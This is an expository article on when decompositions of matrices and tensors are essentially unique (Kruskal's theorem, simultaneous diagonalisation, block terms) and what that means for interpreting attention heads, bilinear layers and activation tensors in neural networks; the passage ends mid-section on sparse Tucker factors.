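# When decompositions of attention, bilinear layers and activation tensors are unique

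## What is being decomposed and what "unique" means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine a network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, which are the intermediate values it produces on a given input. Both are large arrays. Researchers often begin by decomposing an array, which means writing it as a sum of simpler parts, and then try to work out what each part does. One part of a layer might respond to the top stroke of a handwritten 5, and another might copy a name from earlier in a text.

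A description of this kind assumes that the array determines its parts. If a different set of parts adds up to the same array, a researcher who found that set would give a different description with equal support. Whether other sets exist is a fairly old mathematical question. Frank Hitchcock wrote down the main decomposition for arrays with three or more indices in 1927, and psychometricians rediscovered it in 1970. Roughly speaking, an array with three or more indices often determines its parts, while an ordinary matrix does so only if the analyst adds a rule.

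### Matrices leave their factors free

Janzamin, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors*, explain the problem with test scores, in a simplified version of the psychologist Charles Spearman's work on intelligence. Suppose that scores depend on two abilities, verbal and quantitative. Each student has some amount of each ability and each test demands some amount of each. A score is the student's verbal ability times the test's verbal demand, plus the same product for the quantitative side. With the students' abilities in the rows of a matrix A and the tests' demands in the rows of B, the table of scores is M = ABᵀ. Here is a case with two students and two tests:

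```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 1  1 |     ABᵀ = | 3  4 |
    | 3  1 |         | 2  1 |           | 4  7 |
```

Now mix the columns of A with an invertible matrix G, and undo the mixing in B with G⁻ᵀ, the transpose of the inverse of G:

```
G = | 1  1 |     AG = | 1  3 |     BG⁻ᵀ = | 0  1 |
    | 0  1 |          | 3  4 |            | 1  1 |

(AG)(BG⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = | 3  4 |
              | 4  7 |
```

The scores agree in every entry. But the first student leads on the second ability by 2 to 1 in A and trails by 3 to 4 in AG, so the scores can't determine which student is better at quantitative work.

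The same is true for any A and B, because every invertible G gives (AG)(BG⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = AGG⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ. If A and B have R columns, G has R² entries. The R diagonal entries only rescale the columns, which does little harm, but the other R² − R mix one column into another. Researchers often call this a rotation problem, and Janzamin and colleagues write out the case where G is orthonormal, but G can be any invertible matrix.

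A strong enough rule removes the freedom. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes M as σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ and so on, where the u vectors are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the v vectors, and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. When the singular values are all different and nonzero, the decomposition is unique except that the signs of a u and its v can be flipped together. For the score matrix above, the singular values are about 9.47 and 0.53, with u₁ = v₁ = (0.53, 0.85) and u₂ = v₂ = (0.85, −0.53). When singular values are equal, the decomposition is no longer unique. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix equals u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ for every pair of perpendicular unit vectors u₁ and u₂.

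However, the analyst imposes the right angles, which the scores do not require. The columns of A are not perpendicular, and neither are those of AG. If either matrix described the students' real abilities, the SVD would not recover them, and it would return the same wrong answer on every run.

### What a third mode adds

A tensor is an array of numbers with three or more indices, and each index is a mode. Fixing one index of a three-mode tensor leaves a matrix, or slice. The simplest tensor is a rank-one term, the outer product a ⊗ b ⊗ c of one vector per mode, whose entry at position (i, j, k) is the product aᵢbⱼcₖ. The CP decomposition (for canonical polyadic; chemists say PARAFAC) writes a tensor as a sum of as few rank-one terms as possible:

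T_ijk = Σ_r A_ir B_jr C_kr, with r running from 1 to R.

The columns of the factor matrices A, B and C are the vectors in the R terms, and the rank of the tensor is the smallest R for which such a decomposition exists.

The terms of a CP decomposition can always be reordered, and scale can always be moved between factors within a term, for example by doubling a and halving b. The decomposition is essentially unique when it has no other freedom. Janzamin and colleagues argue that the remaining freedom is tolerable in practice. For test scores, someone who knows that mathematics tests require quantitative skill can label the two terms, and the choice of units does not change which student ranks higher.

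To see how a third mode helps, suppose that each test has a written and an oral part. Let the two abilities count equally in the written part, so that its scores are the matrix M above, and let verbal ability count double in the oral part:

```
written: M = | 3  4 |     oral: N = | 4   6 |
             | 4  7 |               | 7  13 |
```

Stacking M and N gives a 2×2×2 tensor with two rank-one terms. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) describes the CP decomposition as a joint factorisation of the slices, in which slice k equals A diag(cₖ) Bᵀ and diag(cₖ) is the diagonal matrix holding row k of C. All slices must share A and B, and only the diagonal weights may change.

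The rival factors AG and BG⁻ᵀ reproduced M perfectly. For N they would need G⁻¹ diag(2, 1) G in the middle, which works out to

```
| 2  1 |
| 0  1 |
```

The off-diagonal 1 in the upper right corner pairs the first student vector with the second test vector. The CP form does not allow such a pairing, so the rival fails. We can also compute the surviving factors directly. Since M = ABᵀ and N = A diag(2, 1) Bᵀ, the matrix NM⁻¹ equals A diag(2, 1) A⁻¹. Its eigenvectors are multiples of the columns of A, (1, 3) and (2, 1), so this method recovers them even though they are not orthogonal.

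The second slice helps only because the two abilities change by different proportions between the written and the oral part. If both abilities counted double in the second slice, N would equal 2M, every vector would be an eigenvector of NM⁻¹, and the factors would be as undetermined as with M alone. The simplest sufficient condition for uniqueness that Borsoi and colleagues give is that A and B have linearly independent columns and no two columns of C are proportional. Kruskal's condition, from the 1970s, guarantees uniqueness in many more cases.

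The Tucker decomposition lacks this uniqueness. It writes T_ijk = Σ g_pqs A_ip B_jq C_ks, summing over p, q and s, so that a small core tensor g can couple any column of A with any column of B and any column of C. CP is the special case where the core is zero off its diagonal. The entry that ruled out the rival factors under CP is allowed in a Tucker core. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that one can multiply any Tucker factor matrix by an invertible matrix and compensate in the core, so neither the factor vectors nor the core values have a direct interpretation. Requiring orthogonal factors reduces this freedom but does not in general remove it. Tucker remains popular for compression, which does not require interpretable parts.

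The uniqueness result for the test-score tensor fixes the two ability vectors on the assumption that scores are a sum of two such products, with the same student abilities and the same test demands in both formats. If oral exams drew on a third ability, or changed what a test demands, an analyst who fitted two terms might still get a single best answer, but that answer would not describe the students' actual abilities.

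### Attention heads, bilinear layers and recorded activations

In neural networks, this question comes up for three kinds of object.

**Attention heads.** Current language models are mostly transformers, which cut text into tokens and carry one vector per token from layer to layer. Each layer adds its result to these vectors, which together form the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens, and each consists of several heads that work in parallel. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote the head in a form that most later work has adopted. With xᵢ for the vector of token i, the head's output at that token is

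Σ_j αᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ, where the weights αᵢⱼ come from the scores xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ.

Softmax attention exponentiates the scores, then normalizes the results so that the weights for each token i sum to one. Language models also scale the scores and block attention to later tokens. Linear attention uses the raw scores as weights.

The four weight matrices affect the head's output only through two products. The QK matrix W_Qᵀ W_K determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix W_O W_V determines what it adds to the stream when it attends there. In the small models of Elhage and colleagues, a head typically has 64 dimensions and the stream 768, so both products are 768×768 matrices of rank at most 64. The matrix problem therefore applies to both. For example, infinitely many choices of query and key directions give the same scores as the ones a program stores.

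Stacking the QK matrices of several heads gives a three-mode tensor. A CP decomposition of this tensor builds every head's QK matrix from the same pairs of query and key directions, and only the weights on those pairs differ between heads. The architecture does not force heads to share directions, so a low-rank fit would itself be a finding. In linear attention, a single head already gives a four-mode tensor, because its output is a cubic polynomial in the token vectors whose coefficients are products of a QK entry and an OV entry.

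**Bilinear layers.** Between its attention layers a transformer has layers that act on each token separately. In most current models these are gated layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input entry by entry after passing one of them through a curved function. A bilinear layer leaves the curved function out:

y = D(Lx ⊙ Rx),

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication and D, L and R are weight matrices (R here is a matrix, not a number of terms). Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, found that such layers cost little in performance, with marginally worse loss than ordinary gated layers for the same amount of training data. In exchange they have an exact description as a tensor. Output o of the layer is Σ T_oij xᵢxⱼ, summed over i and j, with

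T_oij = Σ_h D_oh L_hi R_hj.

The last formula is already a sum of rank-one terms, one for each hidden unit h, so the weights of a bilinear layer are already in CP form, though perhaps with more terms than necessary. If we restore the curved function, the layer is no longer quadratic in x, and a third-order tensor can at best approximate it.

Instead, Pearce and colleagues mostly pick an output direction, such as the one for the digit 5, collapse the tensor along it into a symmetric matrix, and compute that matrix's eigenvectors. Because the matrix is symmetric, its eigenvectors are perpendicular, which makes them unique when the eigenvalues differ, as in the SVD. This uniqueness does not depend on the tensor's third mode.

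**Activation tensors.** For one prompt, the residual stream at a given layer is a matrix with a row for each token position and a column for each feature, meaning a coordinate of the residual stream vector. Stacking these matrices for many prompts of equal length gives an array with the modes prompt, position and feature. Each CP term consists of a direction in feature space, a profile over positions, and a list of how strongly each prompt shows the pattern. This form assumes that a pattern keeps the same profile over positions in every prompt and varies only in strength. That is plausible for prompts built on one template, where the seventh token always plays the same role, but much less plausible for arbitrary text. Recorded activations will also rarely have an exact low rank, so the decomposition only approximates them.

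The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, does not change the model's behaviour. In a CP decomposition, this rotation changes the feature vector of each term but not its position profile or prompt strengths, so the terms are the same ones expressed in new coordinates.

### From the function back to the weights

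Essential uniqueness concerns whether a known tensor determines its factors. One can also ask whether a network's input-output function determines its weights. Both questions are called identifiability, so they are easy to confuse, but the answer to either can be yes when the answer to the other is no.

A bilinear layer with two inputs, one output and a single hidden unit can compute x₁x₂. Its tensor is one rank-one term, which determines its factors up to rescaling. Swapping L and R moves the tensor's only nonzero entry from position (1, 2) to position (2, 1). This gives a different tensor but the same output, so the function determines only the symmetrised tensor, which is the average of the two. The opposite case occurs in attention. Even where the function determines a head's QK matrix completely, a matrix of rank 64 does not determine 64 rank-one parts.

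Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) set out the standard vocabulary for the second question in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The fibre of a function is the set of all weight settings that produce it. Part of a fibre usually comes from gauge freedom, meaning continuous changes of the weights that leave the function unchanged. The matrix G is the standard example. Multiplying a head's query weights by an invertible 64×64 matrix has no effect if the key weights are changed to cancel it, and the same holds for the value and output weights with a second matrix. This gives 2 × 64² = 8,192 directions in which the head's weights can move without changing the function. Other changes that preserve the function are discrete, such as renumbering the heads of a layer.

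Known symmetries need not account for a whole fibre. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single unit that outputs max(0, ax + b). The settings a = 0, b = 0 and a = 0, b = −1 both produce the constant function zero, but no rescaling turns one into the other. A proof that the function determines the weights up to some list of symmetries therefore has to show that every fibre contains only settings related by those symmetries.

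One way to handle gauge freedom is to replace the individual weights with combinations of them that gauge changes leave unchanged. These combinations are the effective parameters, and the QK matrix is one of them. In *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, Konda (2026) derives them for a stack of single-head attention layers with no mask and no skip connections, so each layer replaces its input instead of adding to it. In one example with three layers, vectors of length 4, and query and key matrices of rank 2, the network has 96 weights. Of the 96 independent directions in which the weights can move, 44 are pure gauge and the other 52 change the function.

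Konda also states that a property of the parameters can be inferred from the function only if it is the same across the whole fibre. The size of a head's query weights can't be inferred, because doubling them and halving the key weights leaves the function unchanged. This rescaling does not change the rank of the QK matrix.

Some failures are harder to spot because the SVD of a stored matrix gives a unique answer that still varies along the fibre. In the stacks that Konda studies, multiplying the first layer's value matrix V₁ by an invertible matrix G and compensating in the second layer leaves the function unchanged. But it turns the second layer's score matrix A₂ into G⁻ᵀA₂G⁻¹, which in general has different singular values. The effective parameter V₁ᵀA₂V₁ does not vary, because it expresses the second layer's scores in terms of the original input. In a transformer with a residual stream,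 the rotations that Elhage and colleagues describe are milder, since they preserve singular values and change only the singular vectors.

Fibres also differ in size from one function to another. Suppose the first layer in Konda's model has a score matrix of zero. Every token then receives the same plain average of the inputs, so all later layers average identical vectors. The later score matrices could be anything without changing the output, and more test inputs or more precise measurements would not identify them.

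The rule limits what a researcher can learn from a layer's behaviour, but one who has the weights can also inspect the hidden units. Consider a bilinear layer with two hidden units whose output is x₁x₂. It might multiply the inputs in one unit and leave the other idle, or it might compute (x₁ + x₂)² in one unit and (x₁ − x₂)² in the other, and output a quarter of the difference. The two settings lie in the same fibre, so no test on inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Recording the hidden units can, and someone who wanted to know how the layer multiplies would call them different mechanisms. Konda leaves open which internal observations or interventions can distinguish the members of a fibre.

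## Uniqueness theorems for tensors

The simple condition that settles uniqueness in the test-score example requires both A and B to have linearly independent columns. Two of the modes must therefore be at least as long as the number of terms R, since at most n vectors of length n can be linearly independent. In 1977 Joseph Kruskal published a condition that allows about 50% more terms. Much of the later work relaxes his condition, makes it easier to check, or turns it into an algorithm.

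### Kruskal's theorem

The condition uses the k-rank of a matrix, which is the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. Ordinary rank requires only one set of k columns to be independent, so the k-rank can be smaller. For example, the columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 3 but k-rank 2, because the last column is the sum of the first two. A matrix with two parallel columns has a k-rank of at most 1.

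Suppose that a three-mode tensor has a decomposition into R rank-one terms with factor matrices A, B and C. If

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2,

then the tensor has rank R and the decomposition is essentially unique. In other words, no shorter decomposition exists, and every other decomposition of length R consists of the same terms. It does not matter how the analyst found the terms.

The test-score tensor meets the condition with nothing to spare. Each of its factor matrices has two independent columns, so the k-ranks sum to 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and 2R + 2 is also 6. Now suppose that the oral part weights the two abilities exactly as the written part does. Both columns of C become c = (1, 1), k_C falls to 1, and the sum is only 5. The terms can then mix, because for every number t

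a₁⊗b₁⊗c + a₂⊗b₂⊗c = (a₁ + t·a₂)⊗b₁⊗c + a₂⊗(b₂ − t·b₁)⊗c.

Expanding the right-hand side produces t·a₂⊗b₁⊗c once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. With a₁ = (1, 3), a₂ = (2, 1), b₁ = (1, 2) and b₂ = (1, 1), here are three of the infinitely many decompositions of each slice:

```
t =  0:   (1, 3)(1, 2)ᵀ  + (2, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ   = | 3  4 |
t =  1:   (3, 4)(1, 2)ᵀ  + (2, 1)(0, −1)ᵀ  = | 4  7 |
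t = −1:   (−1, 2)(1, 2)ᵀ + (2, 1)(2, 3)ᵀ     in all three cases
```

In a decomposition of any length, two terms with parallel vectors in one mode can be replaced by a different pair with the same sum, whatever the other terms are. Uniqueness therefore requires a k-rank of at least 2 in every mode.

For a tensor with N modes, the condition is that the k-ranks sum to at least 2R + N − 1. Nicholas Sidiropoulos and Rasmus Bro proved this version in 2000, and merging modes explains the formula. Merging the first two modes replaces the vectors a_r and b_r with the longer vector a_r⊗b_r. *On the uniqueness of the canonical polyadic decomposition of third-order tensors* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2013) cites a lemma that gives the merged factor a k-rank of at least k_A + k_B − 1, or R if that is smaller. Each merger can therefore lower the sum of the k-ranks by one. Going from N modes to three takes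 N − 3 mergers, and adding N − 3 to the three-mode bound of 2R + 2 gives 2R + N − 1. The choice of modes to merge matters because a merged k-rank cannot exceed R.

### Simultaneous diagonalisation

The oldest uniqueness proof also gives an algorithm. Richard Harshman published it in 1970 and credited it to the statistician Robert Jennrich. It assumes that A and B have R independent columns each and, in its later form, that no two columns of C are parallel. Sivan (2026), in *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization*, reviews the steps:

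1. Compress the first two modes so that A and B become invertible R×R matrices. This loses nothing, because every slice already lies in the spaces that their columns span.
2. Draw two random weight vectors x and y, and add up the slices with each set of weights. The two sums are T_x = A diag(x·c₁, …, x·c_R) Bᵀ and T_y = A diag(y·c₁, …, y·c_R) Bᵀ.
3. Compute T_y T_x⁻¹. The factor B cancels, which leaves A diag(λ₁, …, λ_R) A⁻¹, where λ_r = (y·c_r)/(x·c_r).
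4. Compute the eigenvectors of this matrix. They are the columns of A, up to scale. The transposes of T_x and T_y give the columns of B in the same way, and equal eigenvalues show which column of A belongs with which column of B.
5. Solve a system of linear equations for C.

The earlier calculation with NM⁻¹ was a case of this method, with the weights x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1). It gave the columns of A, and the transposed slices give those of B:

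```
NM⁻¹ = |  0.8  0.4 |     Nᵀ(Mᵀ)⁻¹ = |  0  1 |
       | −0.6  2.2 |                | −2  3 |
```

Both matrices have eigenvalues 2 and 1. For the eigenvalue 2, the eigenvectors are (1, 3) on the left and (1, 2) on the right, so these two vectors belong to the same term. For the eigenvalue 1, they are (2, 1) and (1, 1). The eigenvalues are the ratios of oral to written weight.

Uniqueness follows because T_y T_x⁻¹ depends only on the tensor. Suppose that a rival decomposition has factors A′, B′ and C′, also with R terms. The matrix T_x has rank R, so A′ and B′ must be invertible as well, and the same derivation makes the columns of A′ eigenvectors of the same matrix. If the R eigenvalues all differ, each one has a single eigenvector up to scale, and A′ can differ from A only in the order and scale of its columns. For random x and y, two eigenvalues coincide only if two columns of C are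 parallel. The matrix then determines the plane that the two eigenvectors span, but not the vectors within it. (Eigenvalues that differ only slightly are a problem of noise, not of uniqueness.)

The eigenvalues also need to be real. If the first slice of a 2×2×2 tensor is the identity matrix and the second is a quarter-turn rotation, the eigenvalues are i and −i. The tensor then has a two-term decomposition over the complex numbers but none over the real numbers, where its rank is 3. A set of three two-entry vectors has a k-rank of at most 2, so the k-ranks of a three-term decomposition sum to at most 6, but Kruskal's condition requires at least 8. Domanov and De Lathauwer report that the condition is both necessary and sufficient when R is 2 or 3, so this tensor's real three-term decomposition is not unique.

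### How Rhodes proves the full theorem

Kruskal's theorem does not require any factor matrix to have R independent columns. Kruskal's original proof was notoriously hard to follow, and *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (Rhodes, 2013) gives a shorter one. The shorter proof removes terms from both decompositions until simultaneous diagonalisation applies to what is left.

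The smallest interesting case has R = 4 and k-ranks 4, 3 and 3, which sum to 2R + 2 = 10. Suppose a second decomposition also has four terms, and let c′₁ be one of its third-mode vectors. Multiplying the third mode by a matrix that sends only multiples of c′₁ to zero leaves the second decomposition with three terms. The original loses at most one term, because no two of its third-mode vectors are parallel. We then multiply the first mode by a matrix that sends one of the original's first-mode vectors to zero, choosing the vector from the lost term if there is one. Three terms now remain on both sides.

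The three remaining first-mode vectors of the original are still independent, because all four were independent before the projection. The three second-mode vectors are independent because k_B = 3, so simultaneous diagonalisation applies. Two of the projected third-mode vectors might be parallel, but k_C = 3 prevents all three from being parallel, so at least one term has a third-mode vector parallel to neither of the others. The eigenvectors determine that term's second-mode vector, and neither projection changed the second mode. The two original decompositions therefore share this vector, up to scale.

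We now return to the full tensor and send the shared vector to zero, which removes one term from each decomposition. The remaining three terms have k-ranks of at least 3, 2 and 3. These bounds sum to 8, which again equals 2R + 2, now with R = 3. By induction, the remaining terms agree in their first and third modes. Repeating the argument with vectors from those modes removed shows that the rest agrees too.

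Let the gap in a mode be R minus its k-rank. Kruskal's condition is then equivalent to the three gaps summing to at most R − 2. In general, the proof removes a number of terms equal to the sum of the first two gaps, and the condition ensures that the number remaining is at least the third gap plus two. When the first two gaps are both nonzero, the projections change the vectors in both modes, so a shared vector is at first known only up to a linear combination of the removed vectors. Rhodes resolves this ambiguity by swapping which terms lose their first-mode vector and which lose their second-mode vector, then comparing the results.

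### Weaker conditions

No weaker inequality on the k-ranks alone would do. Harm Derksen showed that the decomposition can fail to be unique when the k-ranks sum to 2R + 1. But k-ranks leave out a good deal of information about the factors, and many tensors that miss Kruskal's condition still have a unique decomposition. Here is an example with four terms:

```
A = | 1  0  0  1 |    B = | 1  0  0  1 |    C = 4×4 identity
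    | 0  1  0  1 |        | 0  1  0  1 |
    | 0  0  1  0 |        | 0  0  1  1 |
```

The k-ranks are 2, 3 and 4, one short of the required 10. Since C is the identity, the four slices are simply the matrices a_r b_rᵀ. A rival decomposition with four terms would have to build its own rank-one matrices as weighted sums of these slices. With weights d₁ to d₄ the sum is

```
| d₁+d₄   d₄      d₄ |
| d₄      d₂+d₄   d₄ |
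| 0       0       d₃ |
```

This matrix has rank one only if every 2×2 determinant in it is zero. If d₃ is not zero, the determinants that involve the bottom row force the other three weights to be zero. If d₃ is zero, the top two rows force the products d₁d₄, d₂d₄ and d₁d₂ to be zero. Either way, at most one weight is nonzero, so the only rank-one matrices of this form are multiples of the original four, and the decomposition is unique.

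The same test works whenever C has R independent columns. Tao Jiang and Sidiropoulos proved that the decomposition is then unique exactly when no weighted sum of two or more of the matrices a_r b_rᵀ, with nonzero weights, has rank one. Checking this directly means solving quadratic equations in the weights, so simpler sufficient conditions are useful. Alwin Stegeman gave one that requires the rank of A plus the k-rank of B to be at least R + 2, and the k-rank of A to be at least 2. The example satisfies this condition, with 3 + 3 = 6.

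The example also satisfies a condition that Lovitz and Petrov (2021), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, prove sufficient for uniqueness with any number of modes. For every group of s ≥ 2 terms, the ordinary ranks of the group's vectors, added over the N modes, must be at least 2s + N − 1. In the example, terms 1, 2 and 4 have dependent first-mode vectors, and their ranks are 2, 3 and 3. These add up to 8, the minimum for a group of three. The ranks for all four terms are 3, 3 and 4, which add up to 10, the minimum for a group of four. Under Kruskal's condition, the one dependent triple lowers k_A for the entire tensor, whereas here it affects only the groups that contain it.

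Their proof combines the terms of two decompositions, with minus signs on the second set, so that they sum to zero. They show that such a collection always splits into two parts whose spans share only the zero tensor, so each part must sum to zero. Repeated splitting leaves pairs with one term from each decomposition, and the two terms in a pair must be equal. However, the condition does not raise the maximum number of terms, because it still requires 3n ≥ 2R + 2 when applied to all R terms of an n×n×n tensor.

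A tensor can also determine one factor matrix but not the other two. Suppose A and B are both the 3×3 identity and the third-mode vectors are c, c and c′, where c and c′ are not parallel. The first two terms share a third-mode vector, so they can be replaced by a different pair of rank-one terms with the same sum. But every three-term decomposition of this tensor has the third-mode vectors c, c and c′, up to order and scale. Domanov and De Lathauwer prove several conditions for this partial uniqueness and correct some of Kruskal's results on it. With an activation tensor, partial uniqueness could mean that the data determine how strongly each prompt shows a pattern but not the feature directions.

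### Algorithms and certificates

Rhodes's proof compares two given decompositions, so it gives no way to find one. Simultaneous diagonalisation finds the terms, but only in its special case. In 2014 Aditya Bhaskara and colleagues offered $100 for settling whether a polynomial-time algorithm can decompose every tensor that satisfies Kruskal's condition. Computing the rank of an arbitrary tensor is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect a fast method without such an assumption.

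*An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem* (Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan, ICALP 2026) gives a partial answer. For an n₁ × n₂ × n₃ tensor that satisfies Kruskal's condition, its randomised algorithm recovers the factors with high probability in time (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)^O(k), where k is 2R + 2 minus the largest sum of two k-ranks. This k never exceeds the smallest k-rank. If the k-ranks are R, R − p and p + 2 for a fixed p, then k = p + 2 and the running time is polynomial. If the three k-ranks are about equal, k is about two thirds of R and the running time is exponential.

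The algorithm first projects one mode at random down to k dimensions. It then searches for weighted sums of slices with the lowest possible rank. Each projected factor vector defines a hyperplane of weightings that remove its term, so the rank is lowest where k − 1 of these hyperplanes intersect. The algorithm uses these intersections to recover the hyperplanes and therefore the projected vectors, then recovers the other two factors by simultaneous diagonalisation. The search for the intersections takes exponential time.

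Bhargava and colleagues describe this as the first algorithmic proof of Kruskal's theorem. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026), in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions*, instead credit Domanov and De Lathauwer, whose 2014 algorithm is also not polynomial-time in general. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz also show that tensors with fewer than R terms cannot come arbitrarily close to a tensor that satisfies the condition, which Kruskal's theorem does not guarantee.

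Later in 2026, Sivan answered the prize question with a polynomial-time algorithm that works under the Lovitz–Petrov condition, and therefore under Kruskal's. The algorithm places the vectors from all N modes in one large space, where each term spans an N-dimensional subspace. A random cut through this space leaves a two-dimensional piece of each subspace, and the Lovitz–Petrov condition ensures that the R pieces are independent. Two matrices computed from the tensor take the place of T_x and T_y. Their ratio multiplies each piece by a different number, so an eigenvalue computation separates the terms without searching for hyperplanes.

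Sivan also shows that a computer can check the Lovitz–Petrov condition in polynomial time, although the condition refers to every possible group of terms. Kruskal's condition covers fewer tensors but is harder to check, because computing a k-rank is NP-hard. If a candidate decomposition from any software passes the Lovitz–Petrov check, no other decomposition of the tensor has as few terms. The proofs assume exact arithmetic and an exact decomposition.

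Going beyond 3n/2 terms takes a different kind of check. Laying the slices of an n×n×n tensor side by side gives an n×n² matrix. Each rank-one term adds at most 1 to its rank, so the rank of the matrix is a lower bound on the number of terms, but it can't exceed n. Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024), in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*, use larger matrices in which slices appear several times with different signs. The simplest useful one takes three slices T₁, T₂ and T₃:

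```
| −T₂  −T₃    0  |
|  T₁    0  −T₃  |
|   0   T₁   T₂  |
```

This matrix has 3n rows and 3n columns. A single rank-one term adds only 2 to its rank, because the corresponding 3×3 matrix always has determinant zero. If the rank is 2R, the tensor therefore has at least R terms. The rank can't exceed 3n, so this argument works only for R up to 3n/2. Using more slices raises this limit towards 2n.

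Kothari and colleagues use these matrices to build a decomposition algorithm and a certificate of uniqueness. The certificate is a list of eleven conditions on the terms, such as linear independence of certain vectors and full rank of certain matrices. A computer can check all the conditions efficiently, and if they all hold, the decomposition is unique. For any fixed margin below 2n terms, almost all choices of factors meet the conditions once n is large enough.

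The matrices grow quickly, though. For n = 100, the matrix's count is guaranteed for at most 160 terms, and reaching 160 requires 20 slices and more than 18 million rows. Kruskal's condition already allows 149 terms for the same n. Kothari and colleagues also prove that no matrix of this type can count more than 2n terms.

### Generic uniqueness

The theorems so far concern specific uniqueness, which is checked using the factors of one given tensor. Algebraic geometers more often prove generic uniqueness, which holds for all choices of factors except a set of measure zero. The exceptions satisfy some polynomial equation. For example, two third-mode vectors with two entries each are parallel when c₁₁c₂₂ − c₁₂c₂₁ = 0, which has probability zero if the vectors are drawn from a continuous distribution.

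Chiantini and Ottaviani (2011), in *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank*, prove generic uniqueness for up to (a + 1)(b + 1)/16 terms, where a and b are the lengths of the two shortest modes. For n×n×n tensors, this bound grows quadratically in n and exceeds Kruskal's linear bound from n = 22 onward.

Counting parameters gives an upper limit. A rank-one term has 3n − 2 free numbers, since two of the three scale factors are redundant, and the tensor has n³ entries. If R(3n − 2) exceeds n³, the terms have more freedom than the entries can remove, and a generic choice of R terms belongs to an infinite family with the same sum. For a 100×100×100 tensor, the limits compare as follows:

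| Result | Number of terms | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous diagonalisation | up to 100 | every tensor whose factors pass the test |
| Kruskal; Lovitz and Petrov | up to 149 | every tensor whose factors pass the test |
| Chiantini and Ottaviani | up to 637 | all choices of factors except a set of measure zero |
| Parameter count | above 3,355 | generic choices of terms are not unique |

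A decomposition of a 100×100×100 tensor into hundreds of terms is therefore very probably unique if its factors resemble random draws, but the analyst has no efficient general way to certify this. Finding the terms may also be hard. Kothari and colleagues note that polynomial-time algorithms can handle roughly n^1.5 terms if the factors are random, but that these algorithms rely on properties such as near-orthogonality, which generic factors need not have. Four-mode tensors are easier, because known algorithms can decompose generic ones with up to a constant multiple of n² terms and certify that the result is unique.

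A generic theorem does not establish whether a particular tensor is an exception, and trained weights are not random draws. Training could easily produce exceptions, for example by making two hidden units write to the same output direction, which makes two terms' output vectors parallel. Random initialisation makes an exact coincidence less likely, but a near coincidence is still possible, and generic theorems do not measure how close a tensor is to the exceptional set. For ranks 2 and 3, *Identifiability of rank-3 tensors* (2020) shows that almost all tensors have unique decompositions and lists every exception.

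Generic uniqueness also applies only to tensors whose exact rank is low. Almost all tensors of a given size over the complex numbers have the same rank, called the generic rank, and *On complex and real identifiability of tensors* (2018) describes unique decompositions at that rank as quite rare. A tensor of recorded activations with even a little noise will usually have about this rank. The theorems can then guarantee that a low-rank tensor fitted to the activations has a unique decomposition, but another low-rank tensor might fit them almost as well.

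### Block terms

When two terms share a third-mode vector, one remedy is to combine them into a single part. In the example with third-mode vectors c, c and c′, the tensor is (e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ)⊗c + e₃e₃ᵀ⊗c′, where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the columns of the identity matrix. Its decomposition into three rank-one terms is not unique, but its decomposition into a rank-2 matrix times c plus a rank-1 matrix times c′ is unique.

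Lieven De Lathauwer introduced such block term decompositions in 2008. In the most common form, each part is the outer product of a matrix E_r of rank L_r and a vector c_r:

T = E₁⊗c₁ + E₂⊗c₂ + … + E_R⊗c_R.

*On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor into multilinear rank-(1, L, L) terms* (2018) calls a decomposition of this form unique if every other such decomposition has the same terms, up to reordering them and moving a scale factor between E_r and c_r. The factors of E_r need not be unique. If E_r = A_r B_rᵀ has rank 2 or more, any invertible matrix M can mix the columns of A_r and B_r without changing E_r, since A_r M and B_r M⁻ᵀ give the same product.

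Simultaneous diagonalisation proves uniqueness in the simplest case, where the columns of all the A_r together are linearly independent, the same holds for the B_r, and no two of the c_r are parallel. The matrix T_y T_x⁻¹ then has one eigenvalue per block, repeated L_r times. It determines the eigenspace of each block, but not a particular basis of eigenvectors within it. Projecting T_x onto that eigenspace, along the others, gives E_r scaled by x·c_r. So the tensor determines every block, but not the rank-one pieces inside it.

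*On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* (2013) extends this to generic blocks under weaker assumptions. According to the paper, block terms arise naturally when engineers separate mixed signals, and they often have better uniqueness properties than rank-one terms. An attention head is a natural candidate for a block, because its QK matrix has low rank but no unique factors. But a claim about a block is a claim about the whole matrix E_r, and naming one query direction inside it would bring back the problem that matrix factors aren't unique.

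### Tucker decompositions with sparse factors

The columns of a Tucker factor can be mixed without changing the tensor, because the core can be adjusted to compensate. Orthogonality does not generally prevent this, but sparsity, meaning that most entries are zero, can.

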